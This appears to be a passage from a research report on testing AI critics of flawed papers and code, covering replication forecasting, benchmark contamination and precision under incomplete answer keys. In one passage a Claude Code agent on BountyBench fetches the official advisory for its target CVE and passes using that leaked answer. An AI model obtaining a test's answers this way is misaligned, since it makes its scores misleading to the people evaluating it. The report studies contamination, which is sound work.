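| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams whose best set beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

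In round 1, every team would have done better by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, even though counting only each team's best set of forecasts somewhat inflated the results. The forecasts contained almost no information, because about half of the claims replicated whatever probability the teams gave them.

The Center then released the round 1 outcomes as extra training data, and the next results were better. The best set from each of the 15 teams beat 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, a preprint on the competition, reports that median ROC-AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. About 78% of the claims that the teams rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. The teams' forecasts for claims that failed were still too high, centred on 0.5.

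Round 3 moved to studies of health behaviour. Teams rated 46 claims and were scored on the 41 whose replications were completed. Only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The forecasts still separated the claims reasonably well, as 61% of the highest-rated claims replicated and 29% of the lowest-rated did. But calibration was worse, and claims that the teams considered very likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had grown used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from 41 claims.

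Counting the teams on either side of 0.25 exaggerates both the rise and the fall. In round 2, a team could have beaten 0.25 without distinguishing between claims, because answering 0.52 (the replication rate from round 1) every time would have scored about 0.248. In round 3, fewer claims replicated, so answering 0.53 every time (roughly the average of the first two rounds) would have scored about 0.253, which is worse than 0.25. The gaps in the last row of the table are a better guide. They show a large improvement after round 1 and a smaller decline after round 2, although a fifth of 41 claims is only about eight.

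The new training data may explain much of the improvement. The outcomes released after round 1 came from the same programme as the round 2 claims, so they probably resembled those claims more closely than the older projects did. The decline in round 3, when the source changed, fits this explanation. But seven of the 15 teams in round 2 were new, and returning teams may have switched to better models. Running the round 1 systems on the round 2 claims, with and without the new data, would separate these causes.

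The Center for Open Science would regard automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research only if models consistently scored below 0.20. Noise in the outcomes may make that target harder to reach than it appears. Under the assumptions in the last row of the earlier table, a forecaster who knew which claims were true would give the true ones a 0.65 probability of replicating and the false ones 0.025, and would score about 0.18. Under the 85% assumption, the same forecaster would score about 0.09. A forecaster who also knew the size of each effect could do better in either case.

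### Predicting a failure without finding a flaw

All of these forecasts give the probability that a claim will fail but don't describe what is wrong with it. A system can earn a good Brier score without finding any flaw, because much of the information useful for forecasting is in the statistics the paper reports.

Vu and Faridani's formula predicts whether a study will replicate using only its test statistic, the typical results in its field, and the size of the planned replication. On 70 studies from three earlier replication projects, it had a Brier score of 0.216. Prediction markets, in which researchers could use everything they knew about the topic and the authors, scored 0.220. The difference is too small to call the formula better, but it did about as well as the researchers without any information about how the experiments worked.

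Other systems rely on even less direct clues. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested prediction markets in which people traded alongside software agents on 30 SCORE claims. The agents used 41 features of each paper, including author characteristics, measures of the journal's standing and funding acknowledgements. The mixed markets mostly did as well as or better than agent-only markets, except in marketing and education. With only five claims per field, though, one surprising result could change the ranking. An author's record may well help to predict replication, but a reviewer who objected to a paper on that basis would not have identified anything wrong with it.

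Replication results could still help test critics if the critics had to state their objections first. A tester could then check whether forecasts that use those objections beat forecasts from the p-value alone. An improvement would suggest that the objections together contain information about the studies, but it would not show that any single objection was correct.

### Simulated participants and agents that replicate studies

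Two other approaches have an AI system repeat the study instead of judging the paper. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used models in place of human participants in 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a replication project. Nine of these experiments had replicated and five had not. In one, participants said whether they would travel 20 minutes to another store for a discount. They were more willing to go for a cheap item than for an expensive one, even though the saving was the same.

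The team asked GPT-4o and three small open models each experiment's questions, collected 1,000 responses for each set-up, and applied the same statistical tests as the human replication. They counted a significant effect in the original direction as a prediction that the study would replicate. The headline result is an F1 score of 77%, from Mistral 7B on the 11 experiments where it gave usable answers. But seven of those 11 had replicated, so answering "replicates" every time would have given an F1 score of about 78%.

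The models did seem better at avoiding false successes. At one setting, Llama 3 8B predicted that four of 11 experiments would replicate, and all four had. But eight of the 11 had replicated, so four random picks would all be right about one time in five. Part of this apparent caution may be an artefact. The models often gave nearly identical answers, and when there was too little variation to calculate an effect, Saynova and colleagues counted the experiment as a failure. When they could calculate one, the lack of variation sometimes inflated it. The largest simulated effect was 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2 on the same scale. The human results had also been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on text about them.

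*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more of a replicator's work. It contains 39 studies from SCORE, of which 20 met the replicators' criteria for success and 19 did not. An agent reads the paper and the claim, searches the web for new data where suitable data exist online, writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim replicated. The best agent, which used GPT-5, reached the same verdict as the human team in 76.9% of the studies, compared with 66.7% for the agent using o3.

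These agents were poor at finding new data, and even the GPT-5 agent located all the necessary sources in only 3 of 19 searches. To keep this from affecting the later stages, the benchmark then supplied the human replicators' data and, in the main test, their code as well. The agent was then essentially reproducing a replication that people had already completed. GPT-5 still disagreed with the human verdict on nine of the 39 studies. Some errors arose when an agent translated the code into another programming language and changed the results, and inconclusive answers also counted as wrong.

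An agent's 76.9% and the human forecasters' 73% are both shares of SCORE outcomes they got right, but the figures are not comparable because the forecasters had to judge a claim before seeing any new data, while the agents had the data that settled the question. Neither had to find a mistake in the original paper. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announces a later benchmark for AI peer reviewers, which could come closer to testing that ability.

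## When the model may already have seen the answer

Retraction notices, corrected preprints and CVE records are public, so a critic may already have seen the answer to a test. If a critic reports that Lemma 9 of a withdrawn paper is wrong, it may have checked the proof or read about the error in the author's comment on arXiv. This contamination can happen in training or through the files and tools the critic has during the test.

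### How answers leak

Training data is the hardest place to check for leaked answers. It may contain the retraction notice, the corrected version, the commit that fixed a vulnerability, or forum threads about the mistake. It may even contain the test set, since the data for SPOT, WithdrarXiv-Check and HoF-Bench are all online. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets, which makes them difficult to keep out of later training data.

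Sometimes the test file itself shows that a paper was retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* used a large set of journal articles as examples of unretracted work, but mistakenly included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts, three models recognised the retraction in eight of the nine cases. The label doesn't identify the flaw, but a critic that sees it may search harder and object more confidently.

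Leaks are easy to miss in software too. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns CVE records into repair tasks for other agents. One agent is meant to remove leaked answers, but people who checked the finished tasks still found 24 that gave away the fix. A repository's version history can also leak the answer, because a full copy normally includes the later commit that repaired the flaw. For BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the history only up to the vulnerable version.

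One agent, Claude Code, was allowed to fetch web pages. In one run, its instructions included the title of the original bug report, which contained the identifier CVE-2023-46219. Claude Code fetched the official advisory for that flaw from the website of curl, a program for transferring data, and asked how to exploit the flaw. According to the summary it got back, curl could wipe a security file's contents if the file's name was too long. The agent then went back to the code, and its submission passed.

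A model can also find the answer by accident when it searches the web. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* describes a final stage that searches Google to check for invented papers and theorems. When the tool reviews a SPOT paper, that search might turn up a correction or a withdrawal notice.

Exposure can also lower a critic's score. Before a journal retracts a famous paper, other researchers may cite it for years, so the training data can contain hundreds of passages that treat the result as sound and only a few that mention the flaw. A critic trained on those passages might rate the paper as more reliable than a critic trained without them would. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* cites earlier work suggesting that some models never take an article's retraction into account, even when a question requires it.

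### Three dates

Whether a critic could have learned the answer in training depends on three dates: the release of the work, the confirmation of its flaw, and the model's knowledge cutoff, after which its training data contains little or nothing. A test item is clean if its flaw was unknown to the public at the cutoff. The work itself can be much older. If someone finds an error in a 1998 paper in October 2026, the paper is a clean item for a model with a June 2026 cutoff, even if the paper appears many times in the model's training data.

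Son and colleagues instead filtered SPOT by publication date, keeping only papers from 2024 onwards to avoid GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o had sorted the error reports but was not one of the critics. According to Zhang and colleagues, three of the critics had later cutoffs, which were May 2024 for o3, October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter therefore lets in papers whose flaws became public before a critic's cutoff. It also excludes every flaw that stayed hidden for years, even those revealed after the critics' cutoffs.

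Petersen and Tommasi's geometry preprint passed SPOT's filter, but they had withdrawn it in about February 2024, before all three cutoffs. Exposure doesn't seem to have helped, because neither o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro found the gap that led to the withdrawal.

The filter is even less effective for newer models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives that model's cutoff as January 2025, and the arXiv papers in SPOT were all withdrawn by September 2024. None of those papers is therefore a clean test of Gemini 3.1 Pro or of the Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on it, and both systems' scores on SPOT's mathematical errors may partly reflect memory.

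### How a clean item expires

Auth0-PHP, a library that websites use to manage logins, failed to check properly whom an access token was meant for, so a website could accept the wrong kind of token. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2025-68129* (NVD, 2025), is dated 17 December 2025. The flaw is older, since a Spanish record of it, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68129* (2025), lists versions 8.0.0 to 8.17.0 as affected.

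| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Clean item? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | No |

The cutoffs for the Sonnet and Opus models come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and those for the last two models come from its *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

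"No" means only that the model could have seen the answer. The record was a few weeks old at Claude Fable 5's cutoff, so that model's training data may include it once or not at all. Claude Fable 5.1's training data covers about six months in which people could have written about the flaw. Items therefore expire gradually, but a tester who can't inspect the training data should stop treating an item as clean from the first cutoff after the flaw was confirmed.

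Newer models can quickly make a test item unusable, because they may have seen the confirmed flaw in training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and the training cutoff for Fable 5.1 is five months later than the one for Fable 5. All four models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have a cutoff of June 2026. To test them in early December on flaws confirmed after that cutoff, a tester can use only those from roughly the past five months.

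Testers should also leave a margin between the model's training cutoff and the confirmation date, because the answer may become public early. Security advisories often appear weeks after the fix, and anyone can read the fix in the meantime. Cutoffs are sometimes uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of their comparison of dates because its developer had not reported a cutoff.

### Scores before and after a model's release

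If contamination inflates scores, models should do worse on flaws that became public too late to be in their training data. Luo and colleagues looked for such a drop with LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 repair tasks based on CVEs published between May and December 2025. They tested ten models in four kinds of agent software and compared each model's results on CVEs published before and after its release. Every model did worse on the later CVEs except Claude Sonnet 4.5 when running in Terminus-2.

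Contamination could explain this result, but so could a change in the vulnerabilities themselves. Luo and colleagues noticed more flaws in AI tools such as LangChain, a category missing from older benchmarks. Some types of flaw are much harder to repair than others. The models repaired 46.6% of the flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands but only 10.8% of those that let an attacker insert program code. A modest increase in the share of harder types would lower the average repair rate even if no model had seen an answer. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is weak evidence against this explanation, because a general rise in difficulty should have affected it too. But with so many comparisons on so few tasks, one exception could easily be due to chance.

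Luo and colleagues mainly favour another explanation, that models know the older repositories better even if they haven't memorised the fixes. On an earlier CVE, GPT-5.1-Codex started editing by step 6. On the Auth0 flaw, which became public after the model's release, it spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time while setting up its testing tools. Qwen3-Coder's first successful edit came at step 6.4 on average for earlier CVEs and at step 10.3 for later ones. But this explanation works only if the later CVEs tended to come from projects the models knew less well, because a new CVE can also appear in an old, familiar repository.

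Dividing the CVEs by release date is also a mistake, because a model's training data can end long before its release. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not in the test, came out in February 2026, thirteen months after its knowledge cutoff. All of LiveCVEBench's CVEs would count as "before release" for that model, although it could not have learned about any of them in training. If the tested models had similar gaps, many of their "before" CVEs were also missing from their training data, and the comparison would understate the effect of contamination. LiveCVEBench also tests repair and supplies a user's description of the problem, so its results are only indirect evidence about critics.

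Comparing two models with different cutoffs on the same flaws would separate contamination from difficulty. Suppose an older model finds 40% of the flaws confirmed between the two cutoffs and 30% of those confirmed after both. A newer model finds 60% and 42%. The second group is harder for both models, but the newer model's lead also shrinks, from 20 points to 12. The difference,

(60 − 40) − (42 − 30) = 8 points,

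estimates how much the newer model gained from training on text that the older one never saw. The estimate assumes that harder flaws would otherwise cost both models the same number of points.

### What models seem to remember

BountyBench examines memory more directly. Models are unlikely to guess CVE identifiers, so Zhang and colleagues searched their agents' output for them. Identifiers appeared in 192 detection runs, and in 49 of these the agent named the CVE it was supposed to find. Only 3 of the 49 runs ended in a successful submission. All 3 involved the curl flaw, and in each, the report title already contained the identifier. The run in which Claude Code fetched the advisory appears to be one of the 3.

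No agent that named the right CVE from memory therefore went on to demonstrate the flaw. This is good evidence that memory contributed little to BountyBench's scores, though an agent could have remembered a flaw without mentioning its identifier. The dates of the discoveries point the same way. Of the $9,700 in bounties for flaws that agents detected without hints, $7,920 was for flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff. (These sums count a flaw again for each agent that found it.)

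Vaguely remembering a flaw helps an agent less on BountyBench than on most benchmarks, because the agent has to demonstrate the flaw with a working program. On WithdrarXiv-Check, a critic only has to describe the error, so remembering that a paper's main lemma is false would help much more.

For papers, the best evidence on memory comes from *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, published in April 2026. It tested three openly available models, offline, on 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The articles came from a list of those that had received the most attention on social media, and all three models had training cutoffs at least nine months after the last retraction. The models had therefore very likely been trained on text about the retractions. Each model received an article's title and abstract and had to state whether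 the article had been retracted and why.

| Model | Retractions recognised, of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas independent answers would have produced about 0.5 such agreements, so these answers were not guesses. The models also wrongly claimed a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers on unretracted articles with full texts. But even when they correctly recognised a retraction, their explanations were usually wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity near room temperature to fabricated and irreproducible data, but the journal stated in its notice that the paper had misreported where its materials came from and how the team measured them and processed the data.

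A critic has to find the flaw in an article, and remembering that a journal retracted it is not enough, so the share of useful memories was well below 18%. The test may still understate what the models had stored. They often replied that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they had searched the text instead of trying to recall the article. Larger models may also remember more.

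### Could memory explain the WithdrarXiv-Check scores?

Zhang and Abernethy argued that even if their critics had seen the WithdrarXiv-Check papers in training, this was unlikely to matter. A model goes through an enormous amount of text only a few times, so it probably won't memorise any single document. Later stages of training may then weaken its memory of what it did retain.

Every withdrawal in the set had happened by September 2024, before the cutoffs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third model, o3, had an earlier cutoff and so the least opportunity to see the answers, yet it found the most flaws. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to rule out memory of the answers, but memory is unlikely to explain why o3 came first.

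The retraction study also suggests a rough upper limit. Suppose o3 remembered the flaws in 18% of the papers, the highest rate at which any model recognised famous retractions, and always reported them. If h is its success rate on the other papers, its overall score of 48.2% would be

0.18 + 0.82h = 0.482, so h ≈ 0.37.

Even then, o3 would have found more than a third of the flaws by reading the papers. The 18% is probably too high, because few people discuss an obscure withdrawn preprint and the models usually got the reasons for famous retractions wrong. But it comes from models that may be smaller than o3, so the figure for o3 could be higher.

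The argument has weakened since 2025. It concerns a single document that a model is trained on a few times, but a withdrawal comment can appear on arXiv, on sites that copy arXiv, in WithdrarXiv and now in WithdrarXiv-Check. Repeated copying can raise a model's score on a popular benchmark. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a test in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on a new version of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. WithdrarXiv-Check is far less popular but still in use. Teo and colleagues reported scores on it in October 2026, when its newest withdrawals were two years old.

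A tester could measure the problem with little effort by giving the model only each paper's title and abstract and asking what error led to the withdrawal. The model can't check a proof it hasn't seen, so a precise answer would have to come from memory or a lucky guess. Asking the same about papers withdrawn after the model's training cutoff would show how often it guesses correctly.

### Ways to keep a test clean

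| Defence | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove web search and other tools | Very low, but critics that run code or look up references will score below their real ability | Anything the model learned in training |
| Keep replacing old items with newly confirmed flaws | Constant work, and scores from different months are hard to compare | The model may still know the surrounding code or literature well |
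| Withhold outcomes until all predictions are in | Somebody has to produce new outcomes and keep them secret, and each set works only once | Related public work may hint at the answer |
| Use flaws that are still under embargo | Only insiders can run the test, and only until disclosure | Outsiders can't check the items or the scores at the time |
| Train a model only on text from before a chosen date | Very high | The result may not apply to current models, and later text may slip in with the wrong date |

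The obvious first step is to remove the critic's tools, as Zhang and Abernethy did. If the critic needs to run code, a tester can block only its internet access.

Rolling test sets are the most practical protection against contamination in training. They used to take a lot of expert time, but CVE-Factory prepares a task in 48 minutes on average, compared with 5 to 24 hours for an expert. People still have to check the results. Of 499 tasks that the system reported as complete, 187 failed manual inspection, some because the original software was no longer available. Al-Lawati and colleagues also point out that a changing test makes it hard to track progress. A newer model and an older one can be tested on the same new items, but only while the older model is still available.

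The Predicting Replicability Challenge withheld its outcomes until teams had submitted their forecasts. A similar test for critics could record their flags on new preprints and then wait for authors to post corrections. Those corrections could not be in a model's training data, whatever its cutoff, because they would not exist when the flags were recorded. But the test would be slow, and the critics would probably be obsolete by the time enough flaws had been confirmed.

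Testers can avoid waiting for flaws to be confirmed by using embargoed ones, which are already known but not yet public. A bug bounty programme could test critics on reports it is still keeping confidential, and a security company could use its own undisclosed discoveries. If the critic runs on another company's servers, though, a successful test leaves a description of an unrepaired vulnerability on those servers.

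Long-hidden flaws would be much more useful for testing a model trained only on old text. If its training data ended in 2000, every error confirmed since then would be a clean test item. But such a model would have far less text to learn from, and its weaknesses might not be informative about current critics. Using an older model that still runs is cheaper than training a new one. Anthropic's training data for Claude Opus 3 ends in August 2023, so errors confirmed in the more than three years since then are clean items for it, although it is much weaker than current models.

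Other proposals protect less against memorisation than they seem to. *RealVuln* (2026), a test of vulnerability scanners on 26 Python repositories, acknowledges that the models had probably seen some or all of the code. It includes 120 traps, pieces of safe code that look vulnerable, on the grounds that remembering a file as vulnerable won't help a model recognise the safe parts. The traps can expose a model that remembers only that a file is vulnerable, but a model that remembers the exact vulnerable function can report it and avoid the traps.

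Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing test questions as a model's internal numerical representations, which a model could use to answer the questions but not to train on. This might keep a newly written exam secret, but it can't hide later-confirmed flaws, because the papers, programs and corrections are already public as ordinary text.

Test makers can also publish each item's confirmation date alongside the answer key. Later users could then report a new model's score separately on the items confirmed after its training cutoff, without building a new test.

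## Scoring a critic when the list of known flaws is incomplete

A critic that has never seen the answer key will raise flags that match nothing in it. A tester who has only the key can't tell which of these are false alarms and which are real flaws that nobody has confirmed yet, so the critic's measured precision depends heavily on what the tester assumes about them.

### Measured and true precision

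Suppose a critic reads 100 papers with one known flaw each and raises 1,000 flags, of which 50 match known flaws. If the tester counts every other flag as false, precision is 50/1,000, or 5%. Experts then go through the other 950 flags and find that 380 of them describe real flaws. The share of flags that are real is therefore

(50 + 380) / 1,000 = 43%.

The critic's measured precision is 5%, but its true precision is 43%. At the true precision, a user would need to read only two or three flags for every real flaw. A user who believed the measured figure would expect to read 20, and would probably give up on the critic.

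Measured precision also can't exceed the number of known flaws divided by the number of flags, even if every flag is correct. With 100 known flaws and 1,000 flags, the limit is 10%. On SPOT, which lists 91 errors, OpenAI's o3 had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, which implies about 315 flags per run. A critic that raised 315 correct flags would have had a measured precision of at most 29%.

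Recall on the known flaws is 50% whatever the experts decide. But nobody knows how many real flaws the papers contain, so nobody can calculate what share of them the critic found.

### What testers do with unmatched flags

| Test set | Treatment of an unmatched flag | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | Counts as false | Precision is too low if the list is incomplete |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | Counts as false, with a warning that precision is a lower bound | The same, but readers know about it |
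| WithdrarXiv-Check | Two judge models decide whether it is real | Precision depends on the judges |
| HoF-Bench | Does not affect the score | Extra flags cost nothing, up to five per run |
| MathErrataBench | Does not affect the score | Extra flags cost nothing |

Son and colleagues treated SPOT's list as complete because their case studies had found only one genuine error outside it. That error, flagged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in a materials science paper that gave a surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, making it 10,000 times too small. The specialists in these case studies read two models' flags on a handful of papers, which is weak evidence for a rule that applies to every flag from ten models. If they had read 20 flags and found one real error, for example, the true share of real errors could plausibly have been anywhere from almost zero to 25%. o3 also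 identified a real flaw outside the list, concerning the lifetime of carbon dioxide.

Counting unmatched flags as false becomes less accurate as critics improve. The case studies covered models from spring 2025, which raised many poor objections. A better critic will find more real flaws that are missing from the list, and the rule will penalise it for each one. Son and colleagues advise readers who doubt that the list is complete to rely on recall instead.

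Barkallah and colleagues' precision figures for ArxivMathGradingBench aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds. A few of the matches may be false alarms that happened to name the right lemma. True precision would be below the measured figure if these matches outnumbered the real flaws missing from the list, which seems unlikely.

The uncertainty also makes it harder to compare methods. Barkallah and colleagues' modular method raised fewer unmatched flags than a plain reading, which is an advantage only if the extra flags from the plain reading were wrong. They were able to count wrong flags on another test, Hard2Verify, which contains 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems and labels every step as correct or incorrect. After eight runs, the modular method had flagged 28% fewer correct steps than the plain reading.

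Simecek and colleagues describe HoF-Bench's unmatched findings as "unverified, not false positives" and report only recall. When given briefings, their ten models produced 2,088 distinct findings, and about three quarters of these have no verdict. Some may describe other flaws on the list, because the judge compares each finding only with the CVE assigned to that run, and the benchmark's eight repositories contain 95 CVEs in total.

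*K2-Horizon* doesn't treat MathErrataBench's 717 issues as a complete list, and its scoring ignores flags that match none of them. This avoids penalizing a critic for finding a real flaw that isn't on the list, but it also means a critic can only gain by including objections it is unsure about. That may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's lead on the benchmark.

On WithdrarXiv-Check, o3's precision nearly tripled when its objections were judged by two models, one of them o3 itself, rather than only by whether they matched the authors' comments. The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a judge model may accept a mistaken objection for the same reason the critic raised it.

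### How common unlisted flaws are

SPOT's rule does more harm the more often papers contain flaws beyond the known ones. The best evidence that they often do comes from AI research. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 on a random sample of 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. The checker calls the model once to look for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number that differs between the text and a table, and a second time to try to remove false alarms. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper.

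By itself, the 99.2% proves very little, because the study of retracted articles found that some models report "clear errors" in almost every article they read. Rates of alleged errors also vary widely between systems. *From Euler to Today* (2025), an automated review of more than 65,000 mathematics papers, alleges errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field. MathArena, however, found that nearly two thirds of its earlier sample of mathematics papers had a main theorem that was false as literally written. These systems evidently use very different criteria for what to report.

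Bianchi and colleagues' study deserves more weight because they checked some of the flags themselves. They reviewed all 316 flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Some of the mistakes are small. For example, one paper gives the number of optimiser steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But the reviewers judged 86 of the 263 to be substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. One paper used a ratio of two probability distributions that does not exist in the case it studied, which invalidated three of its four main theoretical results.

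The 83.2% precision may be too high for the whole sample. Bianchi and colleagues were judging their own tool, and they drew the 60 papers only from the roughly 27% in which the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake. Some of the false alarms came from converting the PDFs to text, as when the conversion dropped a square root sign and the checker reported the formula as an error. But precision would have to be far lower in the other papers for unlisted flaws to be rare. Even if only a third of all the flags were correct, the average paper would still contain about 1.5 mistakes.

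If a tester had used those 60 papers as a test set with one known flaw in each, the checker's measured precision could not have exceeded 60/316, or 19%, although its true precision was 83%.

Experts also leave many errors in work they write specifically to test AI. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems with definite answers, run by the research group Epoch AI. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, revising 135 and removing 12. A problem and its answer are much shorter than most research papers, so their author has fewer chances to make a mistake.

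*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the audited version, because they had been losing marks for mistakes in the exam. A critic's measured precision falls in a similar way when the answer key is missing real flaws.

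OSVerify, a system for checking proofs, provides further evidence. One agent breaks a proof into parts and proposes errors, and another classifies each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a test on eleven preprints OpenAI had released, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the errors were repairable, like most in MathErrataBench. Liu, who helped build OSVerify, doesn't say how many of its other flags were wrong.

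In another of Liu's examples, three leading AI systems checked an early draft of a number theory proof over twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the proof. If the answer key had been based on the first twelve rounds, a critic's correct flag for this error would have been scored as a false alarm.

These figures come from AI conference papers, exam questions and AI-written proofs, so they don't measure the rate for papers in SPOT or ArxivMathGradingBench. But there is no obvious reason to expect papers with one serious error to have fewer other flaws than average.

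### The missing control group

Most test sets of later-confirmed flaws include no sound items for comparison. Every item in HoF-Bench contains a flaw, for example, so the benchmark can't measure how often a critic flags sound code. Medical tests are tried on healthy people as well as patients to measure false alarms, because a test that always came back positive would detect every case of the disease.

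False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose a critic reports a serious flaw in 80% of the papers that have one and in 20% of those that don't. On a test set made up entirely of flawed papers, it never accuses a sound paper. Now suppose a journal runs it on 1,000 submissions, of which 50 have a serious flaw. The critic catches 40 of these and wrongly accuses 190 of the other 950, so only

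40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

of its accusations are right. The tester could not have predicted this from the flawed papers alone.

OSVerify's developers included valid proofs in their tests as well as flawed ones. They measured the share of flawed proofs that a system rejects while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. The table gives Liu's results for gpt-oss-120b, which the team deliberately chose as a weak model.

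| Method | Putnam100: 58 flawed, 50 valid | Hard2Verify: 163 flawed, 37 valid | FirstProof-Eval: 59 flawed, 35 valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement by the model | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

The zeros mean that the model could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every proof, not that it never rejected a flawed one. On a test with no valid proofs, the same model might have looked quite capable. However, with 35 valid proofs, the limit allows only one wrongful rejection, so a single disputed proof could change a score considerably.

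Sound research papers are harder to find than valid solutions to competition problems. The obvious candidate is the corrected version of a flawed paper, which covers the same subject in the same style. A good critic should flag the known flaw in the old version and not in the new one. But the new version may contain other flaws that its authors never noticed.

In *KAPPA*, She and Wang (2026) used an automated proof checker on statistics papers whose authors had later published corrections. In one paper, the checker found problems in eight results, but the published correction repaired only one. If a tester used the corrected version as a control, a critic that reported the seven remaining problems would appear to have raised seven false alarms.

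A repaired proof may have another fatal error. In one of Liu's cases, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-drafted proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Corrected versions are therefore useful for checking whether a critic responds to a particular flaw, but not for measuring its overall false-alarm rate.

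### Asking experts and authors

Testers can estimate true precision by having experts check a random sample of the unmatched flags. In the example at the start of this section, suppose experts examine 100 of the 950 unmatched flags and find 40 real flaws. The best estimate for all 950 is then 380, with a margin of error of about 90 either way, which puts true precision between roughly 34% and 52%. This range is wide but far more informative than the measured 5%, and it takes about a tenth of the reading needed to check every unmatched flag.

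The sample of flags has to be random. Bianchi and colleagues' results are harder to generalise because they chose papers that already had a potentially serious flag. The experts also need to be able to leave a flag undecided. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts and several models examine each exam question before their own experts made the final decision, and more than a quarter of the questions still remained uncertain. For each of these, they recorded the source of the doubt and the type of specialist who might resolve it. If experts were undecided about 15 of the 100 sampled flags, a tester could report two precision figures, one counting those flags as real and the other counting them as false.

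A work's authors can sometimes settle a question faster than outsiders. Son and colleagues consulted authors when their own specialists were unsure about a flag. Stump and colleagues relied on authors more heavily for the Leipzig Benchmark, a set of research-level questions written by 49 mathematicians. An AI review flagged 16 potential mathematical flaws, and the organisers wrote to the authors affected. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three others.

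The authors later corrected four more answers after comparisons with the models' solutions. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The fourth did not, so the model's disagreement had exposed an error even though its own answer was also wrong. Testers who score critics need a rule for such cases, because a critic can flag a faulty passage but misdescribe the fault.

The Leipzig authors had volunteered for the project and wanted their questions to be correct. Someone who has already published a paper has less reason to answer a stranger's list of AI objections, and more to lose by agreeing with one. The lack of a reply is therefore weak evidence about whether a flag is real.

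### Checking proofs by computer

In mathematics, a tester can sometimes confirm a flag without relying on anyone's opinion. KAPPA, the checker that She and Wang developed, uses AI agents to translate a paper's results and their proofs into the formal language Lean. Other agents compare each translated statement with the printed one before work on the proof begins. The agents must then follow the paper's own argument, since a different proof would not show whether the published one works.

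One of She and Wang's demonstrations uses a deliberately false lemma that x² ≥ x for every real x because x and x − 1 always have the same sign. The agents could not justify the claim about signs. Another agent then used Lean to prove that the lemma fails at x = 1/2, where x² is 1/4. KAPPA records a problem only after a second agent has confirmed it, preferably with a counterexample like this one.

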